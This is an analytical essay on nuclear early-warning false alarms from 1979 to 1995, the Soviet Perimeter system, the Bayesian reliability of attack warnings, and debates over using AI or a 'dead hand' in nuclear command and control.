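The National Security Archive also quotes a more alarming version from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA. In it, Odom wakes Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then calls back to say there are 2,200. Brzezinski, convinced that the United States must retaliate, is a minute away from calling Carter when Odom calls a third time to say that other warning systems show nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, so it is second-hand. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That contradicts both Brown and the NORAD officers who told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the outset. Brown's version is supported by more detail, though he and the officers all had an interest in showing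 that the system had handled the false alarm.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million to set up a separate test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

### The chip that wrote twos, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and within seconds the number rose to 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Its officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The screens cleared, then showed new missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, followed by 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

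Brown gave Carter a timeline of the false alarm in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The Pentagon called a conference of senior officers, which ended 32 minutes after the false warning was first displayed, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later. The crew of the Pacific Command's flying command post followed the procedure for a conference at that level and took off, even though NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat.

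Three days later SAC's screens showed 2,000 ICBMs, and the crews started their engines again. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the error and find its source. Engineers had installed a software change to catch a repeat of the fault, but it failed. This alert lasted 17 minutes.

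The investigators traced the error to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's messages for transmission. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random, which turned the line checks into false warnings of a nuclear attack. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed no attack, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

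Hart and Barry Goldwater, the two senators who investigated for the Armed Services Committee, found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. Officers could tell because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In 1985, the GAO testified to Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements may be right, because crews can start a bomber's engines without anyone being close to ordering an attack.

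### How often it happened

The June alarms escalated unusually far. At the time, officers assessed warnings in three levels of conference: missile display for duty officers, threat assessment with more senior people, and missile attack with the president. Hart and Goldwater counted these conferences as follows.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
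| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Possible threats therefore came up about twice a week. The GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, but the senators' count of four is probably right. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that officers contained the alarm before it reached a threat assessment conference.

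Real objects in the sky triggered two of the four threat assessments. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. It reported "with high confidence" that the missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to Odom's memo of that morning, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). Odom wrote that, strictly, the duty officer should have called a conference that included Brzezinski and Brown. The officers considered this, but Odom heard the news in a threat assessment conference instead. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that he told Brzezinski the experience was "chilling" and that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

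The other case was in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched missiles for training from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. NORAD's early estimate of where one might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Five minutes later it was clear that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, according to a memo in the National Security Archive's collection. In both cases more tracking data settled the question, so better sensors would have helped.

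Equipment faults were rarer. NORAD's spokesmen thought that a computer or communications device sent false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980. The GAO judged that NORAD could have prevented the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

All three alarms came from a modernisation programme. NORAD began planning the computer system, known as 427M, in 1966 to get faster and more reliable processing. By 1981 it consisted of 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions, and was years late and at least $80 million over budget. Hart and Goldwater wanted to free NORAD from slow purchasing rules so that it could replace obsolete machines sooner. The GAO found no evidence that the rules had caused the delays or the alarms. It attributed the delays to divided management and an order to use standard military computers that were too weak for the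 job, and the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one ICBM and then four more. Relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that rocket flames would stand out against the darkness of space. That night the sun, high clouds and a satellite lined up so that the system mistook reflected sunlight for missile launches.

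Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre, reported the alert as false before he could be sure that it was. He later explained that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. According to a news report in the National Security Archive's collection, he reasoned that it would be suicide. He also distrusted the new satellites. Ground radars showed nothing, but they could not have detected real missiles for several more minutes. By his own account, 23 minutes passed before he knew he had been right. As far as is known, the Soviet leadership never had to consider a response.

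Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed this in 2006, saying that no one would have launched weapons based on a single warning system. The mission had an interest in making Soviet procedures look safe, but other officers would have had to assess the warning after Petrov, and they might have reached the same conclusion he did. Most of what is known about his reasoning comes from interviews he gave after the Soviet Union collapsed.

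On 25 January 1995, a research rocket set off an alarm in Russia. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it from Norway's northern coast to study the northern lights, but to Russian radar operators it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners feared that a single missile exploding at high altitude could blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

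Russian forces went on high alert for about eight minutes, until officers determined that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). If he did, this alarm reached a higher level of command than any of the others. How seriously he considered using nuclear weapons is much less certain.

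### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also used automation to ensure it could retaliate. Its leaders worried that an American strike could kill them and destroy their communications, leaving the missiles without orders. The Soviet Union therefore built Perimeter, a "dead hand" system that entered service in the mid-1980s.

Soviet documents on Perimeter remain secret, so much of what outsiders know comes from people who worked on it, above all Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer whom the journalist David Hoffman interviewed for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). In their account, Perimeter stayed off until the leadership or the General Staff switched it on in a crisis. Its sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and ground shocks, while other equipment checked whether the General Staff could still be reached. If the sensors detected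 explosions and the General Staff could not be reached, authority to launch passed to a few officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the ICBMs in their silos.

Requiring all three conditions reduced the risk of a mistake, since neither a broken communications line nor an earthquake could trigger retaliation on its own. But the conditions were not fully independent, because the leadership would switch the system on during a crisis, when accidents and sabotage were most likely. The duty crew was the last safeguard. Hoffman reports that the designers considered a fully automatic version and that the leadership rejected it.

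Perimeter's crew could refuse to launch if something looked wrong, which a machine would do only if its programmers had foreseen the problem. But the crew would have had little information to judge by. American officers in 1979 and 1980 could telephone one another and check separate sensor displays, but Perimeter's crew would receive authority to launch only after losing contact with the people who could have told them what was happening. The crew would also have trained to carry out the launch. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was troubled that such a heavily automated system left the launch to so few people, according to a passage of Hoffman's book that the National Security Archive cites.

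Yarynich defended the system, arguing that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. Without it, he might feel that he had to launch at once. This is a serious argument, since automating retaliation could give leaders more time to decide whether to launch. However, the argument depends on leaders trusting Perimeter enough to wait, and no known crisis tested whether they would. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American strike. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

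### Sagan and the high-reliability theorists

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, used the American false alarms to compare two theories about dangerous technology. One, high-reliability theory, came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control. It suggests that an organisation can run hazardous equipment with very few accidents if its leaders put safety first, provide backups, train people constantly, let those closest to a problem act on it, and learn from mistakes.

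The sociologist Charles Perrow had put forward the rival theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where the parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and faults spread too quickly for people to stop them. Backups may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

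Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the nuclear record better. The line-checking messages of June 1980, for example, were a safeguard that created a new way to fail. According to the National Security Archive, Sagan also thought that defence officials learned too little because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape rather than the design of the command system. He pointed out that the false alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

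The Berkeley researchers could cite the same events in their support. Each time, independent sensors exposed the error and trained officers recognised it within minutes. The organisation also learned something, since NORAD sent up no fighters in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater thought "in a real sense the total system worked properly". La Porte and his colleagues also objected that they had described organisations with unusually good records and had never claimed that every organisation could match them.

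The disagreement is partly about how to interpret a near miss. Brown found the 1979 alarm reassuring because people had corrected the error before it spread, while Sagan saw it as a warning about the next one. Later events give some support to both views. False events "have not stopped", according to the summary of GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. But Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the failures after 1980 had not led to alert measures, as one would expect if the new procedures were working.

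In 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, believing the warheads had been removed. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and about a day and a half passed before anyone realised the warheads were missing. Several people had skipped checks that would have revealed the mistake. No computer had given them false information, and the Air Force had decades of experience with nuclear weapons. The incident makes it hard to be confident in human safeguards, and it suggests that automated tracking of warheads could be a real improvement.

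### Did people save the day?

Critics of automation argue that people must stay in the warning system because, in past false alarms, people stopped the machines' mistakes from leading to war. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy organisation in Washington, attributes the outcome more to luck. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defence website, calls the claims of near misses "greatly exaggerated", noting that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. That is a fair reply to the claim that the United States almost launched in 1980, but it does not show that the checks would work as well in a crisis.

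The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are better evidence for independent data sources than for human judgement as such. People mostly compared a processed display with data from separate sensors, which software can also do. After the June 1980 alarms, NORAD installed programs that checked each outgoing message against what had come in. Neither people nor software could have made the comparison if every command post had seen only a single merged picture.

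Petrov's reasoning would be harder to automate, because he drew on what he knew of American strategy and of his own equipment. It was also a gamble, since a real American attack that began with a few missiles would have looked much like the false alarm he dismissed. His argument that the United States would attack with many more missiles would have been useless in November 1979, when the screens showed as many as a full-scale attack might involve.

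People can also follow instructions mechanically. In June 1980 SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of a missile attack, and he did so even though NORAD saw nothing. The Air Force later told duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports. If Gates's story is accurate, Brzezinski came close to recommending retaliation because of a simulation. Keeping a person in the loop adds little protection if that person has only the machine's report and an instruction to act on it.

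Better equipment would have prevented some of the alarms. Engineers could program the Thule radar to ignore echoes from the moon, move tests to a separate computer, and check messages for stray digits. But each repair addressed a failure that had already happened, and the next alarm had a different cause. The GAO accepted in 1981 that false reports of launches could occur again "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

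A more serious problem is that every warning was false, so an officer who dismissed them all unexamined would have been right every time. The record shows that people can reject false warnings, but not whether they would recognise a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in June 1980 after officers decided the data were wrong, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one. Automated air defences such as Patriot and Aegis have at least faced real missiles, though under very different conditions.

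The known cases are a biased sample. An alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left nobody to investigate it, so historians would find only alarms that ended safely, whether the danger had been small or large. Secrecy hides other cases. The public learned only from documents declassified decades later that false missiles had appeared on SAC's screens for six seconds on 28 May 1980. In WHQR's *'We were scared'* (2026), Randall Lanning describes coming close to launching one night in 1974, when he was a 22-year-old missile officer in Missouri. One man's memory after half a century is weak evidence of what happened, but the list of serious incidents may well be incomplete.

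These cases are too few to show how likely an accidental war was. If the five main alarms, counting June 1980 as one, were independent and each had the same chance of leading to war, the fact that none did would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any chance from near zero to 45% per alarm. Counting all 147 possible threats in Hart and Goldwater's figures would lower the upper limit to about 2%, but officers dismissed most of those at the first level of conference. The cases do show that warning systems can report an attack for reasons their designers did not foresee, and that separate data helped expose the error in several of them. Researchers would have to give people and software the same mixture of true and false warnings to find out which handles them better.

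## What probability and deterrence theory say about faster warning

Every known warning of a nuclear attack has been false. This would be likely even with excellent sensors, because attacks are so much rarer than faults. Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how likely a warning is to be true. Deterrence theory deals with how leaders and their enemies would behave if warnings came sooner, or if machines acted on them.

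### What a single warning is worth

A warning system can miss an attack or raise an alert when there is none, as *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* explains. To interpret an alert, an officer needs to know how often each error happens and how likely an attack was before the alert came in (the prior probability).

The following figures are illustrative. Divide time into half-hour windows and suppose that the chance of an attack in any one window is 1 in 10 million. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 100,000 windows without an attack. In 10 billion windows there would be about 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 999. It would also give about 100,000 false alarms. A warning would therefore be right in 999 cases out of 100,999, or about 1% of the time. As a formula:

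P(attack | warning) = (0.999 × 10⁻⁷) / (0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵ × (1 − 10⁻⁷)) ≈ 0.0099

If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, the figure would rise to about 9%. Better detection would hardly help, since a perfect sensor would detect only one more attack than the 999 already counted. Receiving the warning sooner would not change the figure unless somebody used the extra time to gather more evidence.

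Real equipment has given false alarms more often than the imaginary sensor, which gives one about every six years. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites between 43 and 255 first-level alarms a year in the American system from 1977 to 1983. Even at the lowest of those rates, and with the same prior, only about one unconfirmed alarm in 25,000 would signal a real attack, so officers have good reason to look for confirmation before they alert the president.

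The reliability of a warning depends as much on the prior probability of an attack as on the sensor. If a grave crisis raised the chance of an attack in a given half-hour to 1 in 1,000, a warning from the same sensor would be right about 99% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the warning would be right about half the time. It is reasonable to take a warning more seriously in a crisis, but officers have no instrument for determining which of these priors is correct.

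How sure a president should be of an attack before launching depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* describes a test that compares the risks of acting and not acting. If launching in error would be 100 times as bad as failing to launch promptly during a real attack, the president should launch only when the probability of an attack exceeds 100/101, or about 99%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%. A secure second-strike capability raises the required probability because it reduces the harm of waiting. Even a prompt launch would not stop missiles already in flight.

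### Two sensors and one program

Adding a second sensor of the same quality makes warnings far more reliable than improving the first does, as long as the two sensors' errors are independent. Both would give a false alarm in the same window only once in 10 billion windows, and both would detect the same attack 99.8% of the time. When both report an attack, the warning would be correct about 99.9% of the time. This is the mathematical argument for dual phenomenology. However, requiring agreement doubles the share of attacks missed, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and waiting for the second sensor takes time.

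The improvement shrinks quickly if some faults affect both sensors at once. The table keeps the same illustrative figures and varies the share of each sensor's false alarms that have a common cause.

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Chance that a double warning is right |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter that reached a similar conclusion without these numbers. Separate sensors are very unlikely to err on the same day, but if they share a failure mode, the system "may defeat itself".

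A program that merges satellite and radar data can avoid such a fault by calculating the strength of each sensor's evidence separately and then combining the two. This applies Bayes' theorem, probably more consistently than a tired officer would. But a machine-learning program trained on both feeds together may learn that an infrared flash makes a faint radar echo more likely to be a missile, because real missiles appear in both feeds in its training examples. If sunlight on a cloud causes the flash, the program may treat ordinary radar noise as confirmation. The operator would see two sensors in agreement, although only one had detected anything unusual.

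Merging the feeds also means that a single faulty software update, mistake in the training data or network intruder can corrupt the assessment of both. Engineers could reduce this danger by sending at least one sensor's data to officers by a separate route, as the Americans did in 1979 and 1980. That would require keeping equipment and staff that managers trying to save money might regard as duplication.

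Governments also choose how much evidence to require before launching. Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" for a policy that requires a report from only one type of sensor, and "launch under attack" for one that requires both satellites and radars to report missiles. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, found that accidental war was "not very probable" with launch under attack but significantly more likely with launch on warning. Barrett and colleagues assume that the United States and Russia require both types of sensor in calm periods but accept one in a crisis. Such a change would be consistent with a higher prior probability of attack, but it would also remove the second check when leaders were most inclined to believe an alarm.

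### Training and testing without an attack

Machine-learning programs need examples, and no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that an early-warning algorithm would therefore be "relying entirely on simulated data". He is right about recognising an attack, but some tasks can use real data. For example, satellites have recorded many tests and space launches, which can teach a program what a rocket's heat looks like.

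The simulations would depend on intelligence about foreign weapons. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, warn that errors in that intelligence would pass into the program. A program trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. They also expect operators to become overconfident, because the program would correctly report "no attack" day after day. Those correct reports would provide almost no evidence of how it would perform in a real attack.

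Testing is even harder than training. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb applied earlier to missile tracks, testers would need 300,000 half-hours, or 17 years, without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Showing a tenfold improvement would take 171 years, and confirming the 1-in-10-billion rate for two independent sensors would take about 1.7 million years. Replaying old recordings is faster, but they contain only past faults and weather. In practice, engineers have to infer the rate for two sensors by assuming independence, and the table shows how much a small error in that assumption would matter.

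The part of NC3 that carries orders is easier to test than the part that warns of an attack. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a STRATCOM instruction that assigns a reliability figure to the step from order to launch. The figure is the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon. Crews can rehearse that step repeatedly, but nobody can rehearse recognising a real attack in the same way. It is therefore easier to measure whether crews will always carry out a valid order than whether a false warning will never lead to a launch.

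*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists features that make using AI in nuclear forces less risky, including low stakes, time for human review, clear criteria for evaluation and a way to isolate the program if it fails. When software judges whether an attack is under way, the stakes are very high, people have little time to review its output, and testers cannot easily say what counts as a pass.

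### Who gets the minutes

Supporters of automation hope that faster warning will give leaders more time to think. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official on the US National Security Council staff, suggested in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a president might make "a more prudent decision" about whether to attack, wait or do something else if software could combine intelligence a few minutes faster than people. Chris McGuire, another former official, argued in the same discussion that AI belongs throughout NC3 and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president.

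The president's time is whatever remains of the missile's flight after everyone else has done their work:

decision time = flight time − (detection + assessment + conference + sending the order and launching)

Falcone and colleagues report that planners allow at least five minutes for the launch sequence alone. Automation could shorten most of the items in the brackets, and a simple model illustrates the possible benefit. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to explain a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. The chance that a false alarm is still unexplained after *w* minutes is then e^(−*w*/*y*), where *y* is the average time needed to explain one. If *y* were five minutes, an illustrative figure, 37% of false alarms would still be unexplained after five minutes, 14% after ten and 5% after fifteen. Moving the deadline from ten minutes to fifteen would let officers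 explain nearly two-thirds of the false alarms that would otherwise be unexplained when the president had to choose.

This benefit depends on someone continuing to check whether the alarm is real. If software saves five minutes by shortening the officers' assessment, the president has longer to think but is less likely to learn that the alarm is false. That may be a bad trade, since the president cannot read radar data.

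Changes in military doctrine may also use up the time gained from faster warning. Launching before the enemy's warheads arrive is an option only because warning is fast enough. Falcone and colleagues argue that merely having this option puts pressure on a president to use it, because letting the moment pass is also a decision with strategic and political consequences. If warning came five minutes sooner, planners could give the president the extra time to deliberate, or they could decide that the forces should be ready to fire five minutes sooner. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?* makes the argument they would probably use for firing sooner, that speed and "nimble deliberations" are central to deterrence and that the United States should avoid any change that might weaken it.

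Even if planners let the president keep the extra minutes gained from faster warning, an enemy could take them away by shortening missile flight time, for example by moving submarines closer. After several rounds of such moves, both sides might have the same decision time as before, with fewer people checking the warnings.

Governments can also lengthen missile flight times by keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. Barrett and colleagues modelled this for the United States and Russia. Their median estimate of the annual chance of a nuclear war begun by mistake fell from 0.9% to 0.5% if one country did this and to 0.3% if both did, provided the other side believed it. These numbers are very uncertain, but the comparison supports the officials' view that decision time is valuable, and it shows that AI is not the only way to get more of it. Davis (2019), in *What Do We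 Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that modernisation should put more emphasis on assuring control and on avoiding accidents and "ill-informed or unwise" use. By that standard, extra time is useful only if it improves the decision.

### Would faster warning make a crisis more stable?

Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. The main threat to it is fear of a disarming strike, one that destroys a country's weapons before it can use them. A leader who expects such a strike may fire first. Better warning could reduce that fear by making a surprise attack harder and giving leaders better grounds to believe that no attack is under way.

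*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) gives a historical example of how better sorting of intelligence might help. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that it held nuclear warheads. Software that linked the photographs in time could have warned them. This is a good case for automation, in a task that left people days or weeks to review the result.

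*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists other possible benefits, including better tools for verifying arms control agreements and safer, more reliable warheads. But Shanahan, a retired American lieutenant general, thinks the risks of much faster decisions and less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also says AI can improve warning but warns of new vulnerabilities and unintended escalation.

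Shanahan thinks it would be especially destabilising if AI could reliably find mobile missile launchers and submarines, which survive by staying hidden. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and an enemy has a 10% chance of locating each one, independently. The chance of locating all five at the same time is 1 in 100,000. If the chance for each rises to 90%, the chance of locating them all is 59%. Independence matters here too, because a single new technique for processing sonar data might expose every submarine of the same design. Suspicion of this alone could lead the country to disperse its forces, adopt a faster launch policy or build more weapons.

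One country's better sensors may make it feel more secure and its rival less secure, and both reactions are reasonable. Vaddi suggested that conventional weapons already circling in the area could destroy a mobile launcher soon after receiving an order. The United States would no longer need to reserve two or three nuclear weapons for that target, and it might eventually need a smaller arsenal. But the launcher's owner would see a weapon that could disarm it without crossing the nuclear threshold.

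Press (2019) argues in *NC3 and Crisis Instability* that countries whose command systems are under threat may take risky steps to protect their arsenals. Hays reports that China and Russia are deploying weapons that can threaten satellites, including those that serve NC3. An automated warning network that works quickly in peacetime could lose much of its data early in a conventional war.

Cyberattacks also weaken the Bayesian calculation. The example treats the false-alarm rate as a fixed property of the equipment, but an enemy who can insert false data can choose when a false alarm happens. Falcone and colleagues distinguish hiding real missiles, which would suit a major power planning an attack, from inventing missiles, which would suit a terrorist group or a small state hoping to provoke a war between others. An attacker inventing missiles would have reason to wait for a crisis, when the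 president's prior was already high. Data from a separate sensor would still help, unless the attacker had compromised that sensor too.

These risks may change as armed forces gain experience with AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. They will gain it quickly in network defence and intelligence sorting, but slowly, if at all, in nuclear warning.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

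In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) drew a much more radical conclusion from the shortage of time. They argued that Russian and Chinese weapons were shrinking the time available to detect an attack, decide and direct a response. Bombers once gave hours of warning, and ICBMs gave 30 minutes. Lowther and McGiffin quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at five times the speed of sound or more, might give six minutes. An enemy that came to believe it could kill the president or cut communications before an order went out might be tempted to strike.

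They considered three other solutions. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an imminent attack. It could also place missiles near its rivals' borders, so that those rivals had equally little time to respond and might agree to negotiate. They thought each option had serious drawbacks, so they proposed a fourth, an AI-based system "with predetermined response decisions".

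War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* gave the fullest version five years later. After each election, the new president would review possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and, during an attack, show the president which of these responses best fitted the situation. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic mode and tell the enemy.

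As safeguards, several different algorithms would perform each task, and a human would step in if they disagreed. Satellites and radars would still have to confirm each other's warnings. Lowther and McGiffin do not want an AI system with general intelligence or goals of its own, and they emphasise that the president would have made every choice in advance. They also point out that presidents do not currently take part in nuclear exercises. A president might therefore have to decide how to respond to an attack within minutes, without ever having practised. Presidents could well make better decisions in peacetime, when they have time to ask questions.

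Critics attacked the 2019 article heavily. Lowther (2019) complained in his reply, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, that they expected perfection from AI but not from people, who suffer from stress, bias and groupthink. He wrote that the United States had avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of protection and that an AI system would need the same. He expected the technology's limits to shrink and believed that Russia and China would adopt it without moral hesitation. He also suggested that the usual order of detect, decide and direct might have to become decide, detect and direct.

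O'Brien disputes the claim that time is running out. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ICBM warhead but slower over a long distance, so leaders would have more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could hit a port but could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines are a real threat to Washington, but have been for decades. The six-minute figure also assumes a nearby launcher, because a missile travelling at Mach 5, roughly 1.5 kilometres a second, covers only about 540 kilometres in that time. O'Brien's argument weakens the claim that new weapons have transformed the problem, but a president facing an attack from a submarine close to the coast would still have little time.

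Horowitz made a broader objection, telling Field that a country with a secure second strike can tolerate some loss of warning time "because you always have the ability to retaliate". Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means the country has already suffered a first one. But their system would not physically prevent a first strike either. It would improve on submarines only by deterring an enemy that the submarines had failed to deter.

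The automatic mode also has to interpret missing data. Lowther and McGiffin mention a program that mastered the board game Go, but O'Brien notes that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a war, the enemy would destroy sensors and feed false data to the rest. A fault or a conventional strike could contribute to a nuclear launch if the designers treated lost sensors as a sign of attack. If they treated the loss as no evidence, an enemy could disable the system by attacking the sensors first. A human officer faces the same dilemma but can look for other sources of information.

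The safeguards are also weaker than they look. Lowther and McGiffin compare their algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up, but this is true only if the algorithms fail independently. If they all learned from the same simulated attacks or used the same satellite feed, they could all make the same mistake. Matching an attack to the nearest scenario is also unreliable. The 2019 article tells policymakers to expect enemies to "act unpredictably", so the actual attack may not resemble any scenario the president considered.

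Much of the proposal's appeal does not depend on a dead hand. A president could take part in exercises and choose preferred responses in advance while keeping the decision. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, aerial refuelling to keep the president's aircraft up for longer, and sealed letters with instructions for submarine commanders. Falcone and colleagues favour a delayed order that the president could cancel if the warning proved false but that would take effect if he died. This carries some of the danger of a dead hand, because the order could take effect without him, but it would allow time for evidence such as actual explosions.

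New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that leaders are unlikely to give a computer authority over their most important decision, but acknowledges that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system is at least a partial counterexample.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Automatic retaliation appeals to some strategists because of a problem that the economist Thomas Schelling analysed during the Cold War. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling argued that a state could instead take steps, such as putting forces on alert, that create some risk of war through accident or loss of control. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

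Even a small risk of war may be enough to make a country give way. If war would be 1,000 times as bad for it as giving way, it should give way once the risk of war exceeds 1 in 1,000. The country making the threat runs the same risk, so the two compete over who will tolerate more. Barrett and colleagues describe such brinkmanship as the intentional manipulation of risks of accidental or mistaken launch.

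A dead hand, a system that retaliates automatically, relies on the related idea of commitment. Retaliation cannot bring back a country's destroyed cities, so an enemy may hope that a surviving leader will hold back or be unable to give the order. A dead hand removes that hope. Giving up the choice makes the leader's threat more credible and leaves only the enemy able to prevent war, by not attacking.

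For this to work, the enemy must know about the machine before deciding what to do. Field recalls the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet told anyone, which defeats its purpose. The enemy must also believe that the leader will not switch the machine off at the last moment. Lowther and McGiffin's design lets the president change modes, and any sensible design would let him change back. Making the machine harder to switch off would commit him more firmly and so strengthen the threat, but it would also weaken a protection against error.

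False alarms add danger without adding to deterrence. A risk deters an enemy only if the enemy can avoid it by behaving differently, but sunlight or a faulty chip could trigger the machine whether or not the enemy attacks. An enemy worried about such a fault might even see a reason to destroy the machine first.

An aggressor can also use automation to commit itself to a threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) imagine that Russia invades Estonia and threatens NATO with nuclear attack if it intervenes. Normally NATO might doubt the threat, because it could retaliate and because the norm against using nuclear weapons is strong. It might doubt the threat less if a computer controlled the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz have tested this idea in an experiment on British respondents. Automation may add more credibility to this kind of threat than to a threat of retaliation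 after a nuclear attack, which is already fairly believable. If so, a technology that Americans adopted for defence could be most useful to a state that wanted to seize territory.

### The numbers nobody can measure

Judgements about the risk of nuclear war usually depend on intuition, according to a study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Barrett and colleagues instead combined the record of false alarms with estimates of how often crises occur and how leaders would react. They put the average annual chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia begun by mistake at 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold difference. When they assumed that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1% and the lower end of the range to 0.001%.

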